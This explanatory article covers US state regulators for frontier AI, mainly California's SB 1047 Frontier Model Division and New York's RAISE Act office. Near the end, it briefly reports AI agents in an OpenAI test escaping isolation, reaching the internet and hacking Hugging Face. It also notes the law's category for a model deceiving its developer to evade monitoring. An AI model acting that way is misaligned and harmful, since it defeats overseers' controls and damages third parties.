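# State regulators for frontier AI models, and the objection that they are unelected

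## What a frontier AI regulator is and why states proposed one

A frontier AI regulator is a government office that oversees the companies building the most capable AI models. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed one, the Frontier Model Division, as part of a bill known as SB 1047. Legislators removed the office from the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the rest in September. New York has since set up its own office. Opponents object that unelected officials would hold too much power over an industry. Supporters answer that the work needs permanent expert staff, which a legislature does not have.

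### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data so that a single model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, uses the term in that sense. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, instead define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert design a biological weapon or by evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

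They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law. A company needs to know whether a law covers it, ideally before it spends money on training, and it can't tell from a phrase like "could be dangerous". Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies. SB 1047 set it at 10^26, the figure President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold one-tenth as high, at 10^25.

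Wiener explained why he chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) analysis of the bill. He wrote that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest models of early 2024, such as GPT-4, had probably used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests on those models had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. A model above 10^26 would be larger than any yet tested, so on his reasoning its developer should test it, even though crossing the threshold is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

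Compute also has practical advantages. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results are available only after training and the effects on society can be seen only after release. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large training runs use scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and that using compute keeps the burden on a few rich companies.

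A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that any training-compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. The coalition also objected that a threshold equates size with risk, so the law would miss small malicious models and burden large responsible ones. Caputo notes that developers now also improve models by having them compute for longer while answering a question, which a count of training operations can miss. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as a simple first filter.

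Legislators have paired the compute threshold with other tests. SB 1047 added a training cost threshold of $100 million. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), but reserves some duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Under that law, a small company with a very powerful model must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but need not publish a safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against tests of company size because small firms can have influential models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

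### What a regulatory agency does

The staff of a regulatory agency work on one field all year. They collect reports from companies, check them, fill in details that the statute left open, and act when a company doesn't meet its obligations. Legislators, by contrast, write statutes and then turn to other business. Judges decide the disputes that parties bring to them, and the state attorney general investigates suspected violations and sues.

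In New York, large developers register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may also adopt rules to carry out the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Government Technology. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit for these cases, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

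Anderljung and colleagues describe a much stronger agency, a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, require audits, publish the names of violators and impose fines. The strongest option they discuss is licensing, under which a company needs permission before it releases a model or even trains one. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and SB 1047 did not include it.

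Agency officials issue both regulations and guidance, and the difference matters for any complaint about unelected rule-makers. A regulation binds companies as a statute does, and officials may adopt one only where the legislature has delegated that power to them. Guidance is advice on how to comply, and a company may depart from it, though a court or prosecutor may later give it weight. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division was to issue regulations updating the compute threshold and guidance on the kinds of AI safety event likely to amount to a state of emergency (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

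The March 2024 version of the bill would in effect have made advice compulsory. It required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included advice from the Division and from NIST, the federal standards institute, as well as industry best practice. The industry coalition complained that nobody could tell which documents counted, and the Senate committee agreed that the language was arguably too vague.

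### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", meaning models above both the compute threshold and the cost threshold. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists the final version's requirements for their developers. They had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as the spread of chemical or biological weapons, a mass-casualty event or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They had to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year, publish it in redacted form and share it with the attorney general. They also had to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse, and be able to shut down every copy under their control. Before using or releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. An outside auditor would check their compliance each year.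 The bill also required developers to report safety incidents and protected employees who raised concerns.

Three state laws have followed:

- **California, SB 53.** Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers must disclose safety information, and whistleblowers gain protection.
- **New York, RAISE Act.** The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. She signed the final, amended text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California.
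- **Illinois, SB 315.** It starts in 2027, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes.

### The case for a specialised regulator

Every argument for a regulator assumes that frontier models could do serious harm, and in 2024 opponents disputed even that. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction". That charge is now harder to defend. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. They also report that Anthropic added safeguards to a model the following month because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But a product's danger does not by itself justify a new agency. Supporters of one rely on four further premises, which do not all support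 it equally well.

**Companies have financial reasons to underinvest in safety.** A developer earns the revenue from a model, while much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They doubted that special forms of corporate governance would change this. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with the letter. A year before the letter, Anderljung and colleagues had similarly concluded that self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said that big technology companies should not be "grading their own homework".

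Bommasani and colleagues point out that tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products and that oil companies did not share all they knew about climate risk with policymakers. Some commenters on a draft of the study found the comparison unfair because AI companies voluntarily publish safety reports and submit to outside testing. The researchers said they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they did find the industry opaque on important points. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosure about reducing risks and 15% for disclosure about their models' effects after release.

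All this is good evidence that someone outside the company should check its work, but weak evidence for a new agency, since private auditors, lawsuits or an existing prosecutor could also supply outside pressure. The employees' letter called on companies to accept principles of openness, and it was the Assembly committee that connected the letter to SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute offered legislators a choice between audits by the Division and audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. The second option gives a public body far less to do, though the government would still have to decide which auditors are competent.

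**The technology changes faster than statutes.** SB 1047's thresholds illustrate the problem. Anyone who retrained, or "fine-tuned", a covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 operations became legally responsible for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The Assembly committee noticed that this left the developer answerable for modifications using almost a third as much compute as the 10^26 threshold for training a model from scratch. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of words. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The main threshold could also prove wrong, because models trained with 10^25 operations might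 turn out to be dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 harmless.

The committee's remedy was to let the Division revise the compute figures by regulation from 2027. Revisions had to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards, and only the legislature could change the $100 million cost figure. This is an argument for delegating the power to adjust rules without a new statute, but it does not settle who should hold that power. The final bill gave the task of updating the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, alongside a new nine-member board.

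Legislatures can also act quickly. New York replaced the text of the RAISE Act about three months after Hochul signed it, according to the chronology in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that legislative leaders had agreed to the changes when she signed, so the example is weaker evidence of speed than the dates suggest. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53. The case for delegation is strong for a threshold that may need revision every year, but much weaker for the basic duties of developers.

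**The state needs technical staff who can evaluate the reports.** A safety protocol is of little use to a government that cannot judge its quality. In the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators argue that reporting lets the government monitor effectively if threatening capabilities emerge. This assumes that officials can recognise those capabilities. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the subject was so complex that independent audits and more resources for the Division might be critical. Bommasani and colleagues write that incident reporting works when the receiving agency has enough staff to review the reports, which can be expensive. They cite estimates in the billions of dollars over ten years for a federal programme of cyber-incident reports. A frontier AI office would deal with far fewer companies.

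This is some reason to favour a specialised body, since a few experts working together can learn from every developer's reports in a way that experts scattered across departments cannot. The body need not be a new agency. New York put its office inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could borrow the testing facilities and expertise of federal AI institutions. But a lack of expertise can also be a reason not to regulate. Several commenters on their draft doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI at all, and some warned that guardrails designed without it could be counterproductive.

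**Some reports must stay confidential.** A report detailing how a model could help build a weapon, or how a company protects its model from theft, would help people who want to build the weapon or steal the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to collect only clearly necessary information, hold it securely and show it to few staff. Bommasani and colleagues see little risk in giving trade secrets to a government that can guarantee good security. According to Bot Mutiny, New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

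Confidential reports need a trusted recipient in government. This could be an attorney general, whose office would have received developers' protocols under SB 1047, but companies may hesitate to confide in the office that sues them. In aviation, NASA runs the confidential safety reporting system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. This is a reason to separate the office that reads reports from the one that prosecutes, though not necessarily to create a new agency, since NASA already existed when it took on the work. Confidentiality also has a drawback that supporters tend to overlook. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are frequently the first to notice harm, and the public cannot easily judge a regulator without seeing its evidence.

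Neither group of researchers recommended a new agency. Anderljung and colleagues said they took no position on whether a new or an existing body should supervise frontier AI, though they called the question very important. Bommasani and colleagues argued neither for nor against any bill. They proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which accepts that developers know their technology best but has someone independent check their claims. They wrote that dealing with AI's harms does not necessarily require AI-specific powers, and advised agencies to first check their existing powers for gaps. Together, the premises make a good case for public oversight by people with technical knowledge and some power to update the rules. Whether those people need a new agency depends on what existing departments can do.

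### Why states acted before Congress

The dangers that SB 1047 addressed do not stop at a state border, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as weapons proliferation. But Wiener told the Senate committee that California had an "indispensable role" because joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. Anthropic, which would have come under the bill and gave it measured support, also doubted that Congress would deal adequately with catastrophic risks. States had already filled what Kohler calls a "perceived vacuum of congressional inaction" on other issues. More than a dozen, for example, had passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018. California also had a claim to regulate because many of the leading developers were based there.

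The doubt about Washington proved justified. Biden's executive order had required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on their training, security and test results. But a later president could revoke the order, and President Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said New York and California were setting a common benchmark "as the federal government lags behind". As of November 4, 2026, Congress had still passed no law with general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

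State legislators were acting partly as stand-ins for Congress, and some admitted it. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own. The White House is trying to remove state laws without waiting for a federal one. An executive order of December 11, 2025, summarised in a legal alert on Mondaq, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge to obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

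## California's Frontier Model Division, from first draft to veto

California's attempt to act before Congress included a new state office from the start. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. His first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already placed a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Legislators redesigned the Division in June and removed it in August. The three main designs were:

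| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Department of Technology | Government Operations Agency | No Division; three of its tasks go to the Government Operations Agency |
| **Leadership** | No head or board named in the bill | Five-member Board of Frontier Models directs the Division | Nine-member board approves the agency's regulations and guidance |
| **Powers** | Reviews certifications, issues standards, accredits auditors, publishes anonymised incident reports | Mostly the same, plus regulations updating the compute thresholds | Agency updates thresholds, regulates audits and issues safety guidance |
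| **Outside audits** | Where the developer thinks them appropriate | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory from 2026 |
| **Funding** | Fees limited to the cost of the work | Fees limited to the cost of the work | No fee and no dedicated fund |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general sues, with advice from the Division | Attorney general sues, with advice from the Division | Attorney general sues; penalties on developers require harm or an imminent threat |

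### March 2024: a unit of the Department of Technology

The Department of Technology, whose director is also the state's chief information officer, approves and oversees the state government's own computer projects. SB 1047 would have given the department very different work. The Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing the March 20 version, described the Division as the central government body overseeing frontier AI development in California. But the bill did not name a head for the Division or set rules for choosing one.

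The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which makes only small corrections to the March one, gives the Frontier Model Division twelve duties. The Division was to review developers' annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings, advise the attorney general on possible violations, and issue guidance, standards and best practices. It was also to accredit outside auditors for three years at a time and publish anonymised incident reports. It would have run confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, advised legislators on request, and drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a covered model had injured. One advisory committee would have dealt with open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, and another would have advised the governor on when to declare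 a state of emergency over AI.

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, the ability to help cause a critical harm. If it could, it sent the Division a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol and give the Division a copy. It also had to test the model after training and certify its compliance every year in a document signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

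The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The Senate committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Developers only had to decide whether they could make the determination, and the committee expected most could not. Those developers could then train the model with the safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

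In this version, the Division had no express power to issue regulations, but its advice was part of the "covered guidance" that developers had to implement. Their protocols also had to meet any other criteria it set out in guidance. Officials could therefore have added to developers' obligations by publishing new guidance, with no board above them to approve it.

### June 2024: a board and the power to change thresholds

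At its June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would choose three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one. The governor could also appoint an executive officer, subject to Senate confirmation, to run the board's administration, and could dismiss that officer at will.

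The committee added the board because it was making the Division responsible for updating the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027 and for accrediting outside auditors. From January 1, 2028, the committee's changes would require a developer to get a certificate of compliance from one of these auditors before using or releasing a covered model. The committee reasoned that the Division would then decide both which companies fell under the bill and "how strictly to enforce compliance". It wanted a board to ensure transparency, accountability and public participation, and hoped that members with different perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

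The worry was reasonable, because an office with both powers could widen the law's scope and choose the people who judged compliance. But the June amendments set no terms for the board's members, no grounds for removing them and no rule on conflicts of interest, so an employee of a regulated company could have taken the industry seat. The governor would have chosen a majority of the board as well as its executive officer. The committee recognised that the design was unfinished and recorded Wiener's promise to define the board's structure and responsibilities more fully.

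The same amendments that gave the Division a say over which models the law covered took away much of its say over what developers had to do. The committee deleted the duty to implement covered guidance and required developers only to "consider" the Division's advice. It also deleted the rule that protocols must meet the Division's extra criteria, and removed the Division's right to demand additional information in the annual certifications. The Division's workload would still have grown, because the committee abolished the exemption for developers who had certified their own models as safe. Everyone who trained a covered model would have had to assess its risks and report to the Division.

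Two weeks later, legislators removed the auditing power, striking out the accreditation scheme and the certificate that developers needed before release. Under the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would hire an auditor once a year from 2028, and the Division would only issue guidance on how to conduct an audit. The board stayed, although the change removed half of the committee's reason for having one. The July version also let the Division's employees report violations by the Division to the State Auditor.

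### August 2024: the Division removed

Wiener removed the Division in amendments announced on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, attributed the removal to some stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic was among the companies that had opposed the Division. Calvin, writing as a supporter defending a compromise, said the change kept the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and issuing regulations for auditors. All three went to the Government Operations Agency.

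The amended bill left several other duties unassigned. No office would review developers' filings and publish a summary, or publish anonymised incident reports. The emergency guidance, both advisory committees, the fees and the fund that would have held them were also dropped, as the successive digests of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. The bill lost its jury instructions too, but kept some of their contents as factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

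In exchange, the bill relied more on public disclosure and private auditors. Developers would publish their protocols and audit reports themselves, blacking out only what they needed to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information. Annual audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the July version, and auditors would have to follow binding regulations instead of guidance.

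The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed, gave the agency until January 1, 2027 to issue its first audit regulations, so auditors could have worked for a year without any. The drafting also shows signs of haste. The clause requiring auditors to follow the agency's regulations mistakenly refers to the subdivision on compute thresholds, and the penalty meant for auditors who misrepresent their findings refers to the wrong paragraph. A court would probably have interpreted both provisions as intended.

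The board grew from five members to nine, and most of the new seats were for named kinds of expertise:

- **The governor, with Senate confirmation:** five members. They were one person from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **The Speaker of the Assembly:** two academics with expertise in AI.
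- **The Senate Rules Committee:** two members of its choice.

The enrolled version also added restrictions on board members that the June version lacked. Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years. They could not take up work incompatible with their duties, or hold a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, either when appointed or while serving. The industry member would therefore have had to come from a company the board did not regulate, or give up any stake in a regulated one. This would have protected against conflicts of interest, but made it harder to recruit people who knew how the largest developers work.

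The rules on independence conflicted. Members were to be "free of direct and indirect external influence" and could not take instructions from anyone, but each served "at the pleasure of" the person or committee that had appointed them, who could dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, a majority. The governor could not lawfully tell those members how to vote, but could replace any who voted against the governor's wishes.

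In June the board directed an office with its own staff and duties. By August its only specified task was to approve or reject regulations and guidance submitted by the Government Operations Agency. The enrolled bill gave the board no power to write rules itself, investigate a company or see a developer's confidential reports, although Calvin wrote that the board would oversee the agency's work on the bill.

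### Following a report and an incident through the bill

Suppose a company had trained a covered model and had to account for its safety. These changes would have altered the route its safety document took.

The March version required a company to send its protocol to the Division, and to send an updated copy within ten business days of any change. Each year the company also had to submit a signed certification describing the dangers the model might pose and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Division staff would review the certification, publish a summary of what they had learned from all the companies, and warn the attorney general if they suspected a violation. That warning could have had considerable force under the April version, which required the attorney general to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law, but by July suing was optional.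 The June and July versions otherwise kept the same filing process and, starting in 2028, added an auditor's certificate or report.

In the August version, the company publishes a redacted protocol and sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general, who may ask for the full document. The company also sends the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model, and every year after that. The enrolled version does not require anyone in government to review these documents. The Government Operations Agency does not receive them, which is a weakness because the agency was supposed to write the safety guidance. The July version had required the Division to review its guidance every two years in light of the certifications. After August, the officials writing the guidance would have had to rely on the published, redacted documents or on whatever the attorney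 general chose to share.

Every version of the bill gives the company 72 hours to report a theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Under the March version, the report goes to the Division, which publishes it without identifying details and can advise the attorney general to act. The emergency committee can advise the governor to declare a state of emergency. The June version keeps this process but requires the company to report only thefts that demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. Under the August version, the report goes only to the attorney general, and no one has to publish it.

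The August amendments also largely ended fines for violations that had caused no harm. Before then, a court could fine a developer for inadequate precautions even if no damage had followed, though it could order a model shut down or deleted only after harm or when a threat was imminent. Under the amended bill, for violations from 2026 on, the attorney general could seek a penalty from a developer only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

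The attorney general could probably still have sought a penalty from a developer whose poor security allowed a theft, since theft is on the list, but probably not from one whose shutdown system failed a test without any damage or imminent danger. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, but Calvin notes that California law allows injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. The attorney general could have sought penalties from a dishonest auditor before anyone was hurt, but in most cases not from the developer whose precautions the auditor had misrepresented.

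### What the Division could not do

No version of the bill required a developer to ask the Division for permission to train or release a model. The bill prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer first judged whether its model posed such a risk, and only a court could overrule that judgement. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

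The June amendments came closer to licensing than that phrase suggests. A developer without an auditor's certificate could not have lawfully released its model after 2027, and the Division would have decided which auditors could issue one. The Division could not have rejected a model itself, since that decision belonged to the auditor. But for a company refused a certificate, there would have been little practical difference from being denied a license. After legislators removed the certificate requirement on July 3, a bad audit could embarrass a developer or help the attorney general's case, but it could not block a release.

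The Division also lacked most of the powers people associate with a strong regulator. It could not sue, impose fines, order a shutdown, enter a company's premises or test a model itself. Legislators gave the audits to private firms. The Division could ask the operators of large computing clusters for records of customers who had used enough computing power to train a covered model, which might have revealed a developer that was avoiding the law. Developers would mostly have sent it what the bill required.

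Elected officials and judges made the final decisions on much of the rest. Only the governor could declare a state of emergency, regardless of the Division's advice. The state's Judicial Council could decline the Division's jury instructions, and the Division could not spend its fees until the legislature released them. The Division was a modest office compared with the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed, which would have had powers to inspect and fine. Its greatest power over developers' conduct was issuing binding guidance under the March version of the bill, but that power had been removed by the time the Assembly committee finished with the bill in June.

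### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, when the bill still placed the Division in the Department of Technology. The Assembly Privacy Committee unanimously approved a redesigned version of the Division in June, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill no longer included the Division when the full Assembly passed it on August 28, so the Senate was the only full chamber to vote for a version containing it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) gives the Assembly margin as 41 to 9. That was probably an early count, since 41 is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber and members may add their votes after the result. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on August 29.

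Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The Hill quoted his warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might curtail useful innovation. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using its AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even basic functions.

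Newsom did not give the board as a reason for his veto. His summary of the bill described the board as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models", which overstated its role in the enrolled version. The lack of an objection is only weak evidence that he would have accepted the board, and no evidence about the Division, which Wiener had already removed. A stronger regulator also could not have met his main objection. The Government Operations Agency and the board could adjust the compute thresholds, but the $100 million cost threshold would still have kept small, specialised models outside the law.

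## State offices created or proposed since the veto

New York has come closest to creating the kind of office that California abandoned. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a single office register the largest developers, read their reports and write rules, and makes those developers pay for it. California's second attempt, SB 53, divides similar work among three existing bodies. Illinois requires outside audits.

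### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that was stricter than the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but did not create an office. That version would have applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

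When Hochul signed that version, she wrote in a memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text she had agreed with legislators borrows heavily from SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

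The amendment removed the act's strictest rule, a ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. It also added registration and created the new office, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on the day Hochul signed it. The bargain left the new regulator administering a law that is mainly about disclosure.

The most important document under the amended act is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risks. It serves much the same purpose as the safety and security protocol in SB 1047. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, have to write and publish one. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.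 A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

Under the RAISE Act, a developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not, even when nobody has been hurt. In that respect the act is tougher than the final version of SB 1047. But it sets no minimum safety standard for the framework, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. Because a company that promises more and falls short breaks the law, cautious developers have a reason to promise less.

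### DIGIT's place, leaders and staff

The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the office's structure in one sentence. It places the office within the Department of Financial Services, to report to the department's superintendent and implement the act. It does not create the post of director, so it has no rules on a director's qualifications, term or removal. It also sets no budget or staff size. The last version of SB 1047 described its board in far more detail.

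The governor appoints the superintendent, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address in early 2026, and on September 21 she introduced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school and previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul called him the new "sheriff of AI street" (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*).

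WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Department of Financial Services employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, with help from the state's information technology office and its homeland security and emergency services division. More full-time staff would join DIGIT "in the coming weeks and months", but a little over three months before the law was due to start, DIGIT had announced only one full-time hire of its own. Neither Spangler nor WRFA mentions a director above Gilman.

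Under the act, the department divides the full cost of administering the law, including staff and indirect costs, among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act does not set the basis for these shares, which could be revenue, the number of models or an equal split among the companies. Because so few companies share the cost, the choice could matter a good deal to the smaller ones.

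### Registration

EconoTimes reported that the department opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The requirement also covers companies based elsewhere if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. Universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a New York research consortium, are exempt.

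A company registers by filing a disclosure statement that gives its names, addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so a company with widely spread shares has no owners to list. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information materially changes. DIGIT publishes the list of companies that have filed.

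No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without having a current statement on file and paying its share of the costs. Unlike a licensing agency, DIGIT has no grounds under the act for turning away a company that files accurate information and pays. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The fines clause refers to a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model belonging to a large developer.

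### Incident reports and risk summaries

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. DIGIT must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Smaller developers are also required to report incidents, though the act's penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

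The RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. SB 1047 would have required companies to report thefts of model weights. Under the RAISE Act, a theft or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or harm on the catastrophic scale described above. The only category that requires no damage is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

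A case from July 2026 shows how much this definition could leave out. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. According to Narayan, the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, the incident could qualify only as deception, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely found a gap in its defences. California's law, already in force at the time, uses the same definition.

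DIGIT might still learn about such dangers from the summaries that large developers must send it of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT agrees to. They are probably the most valuable information the office will receive, because the public has no other regular way to learn about unreleased models. But the summaries come from the companies' own assessments, and the act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company or test a model to check them.

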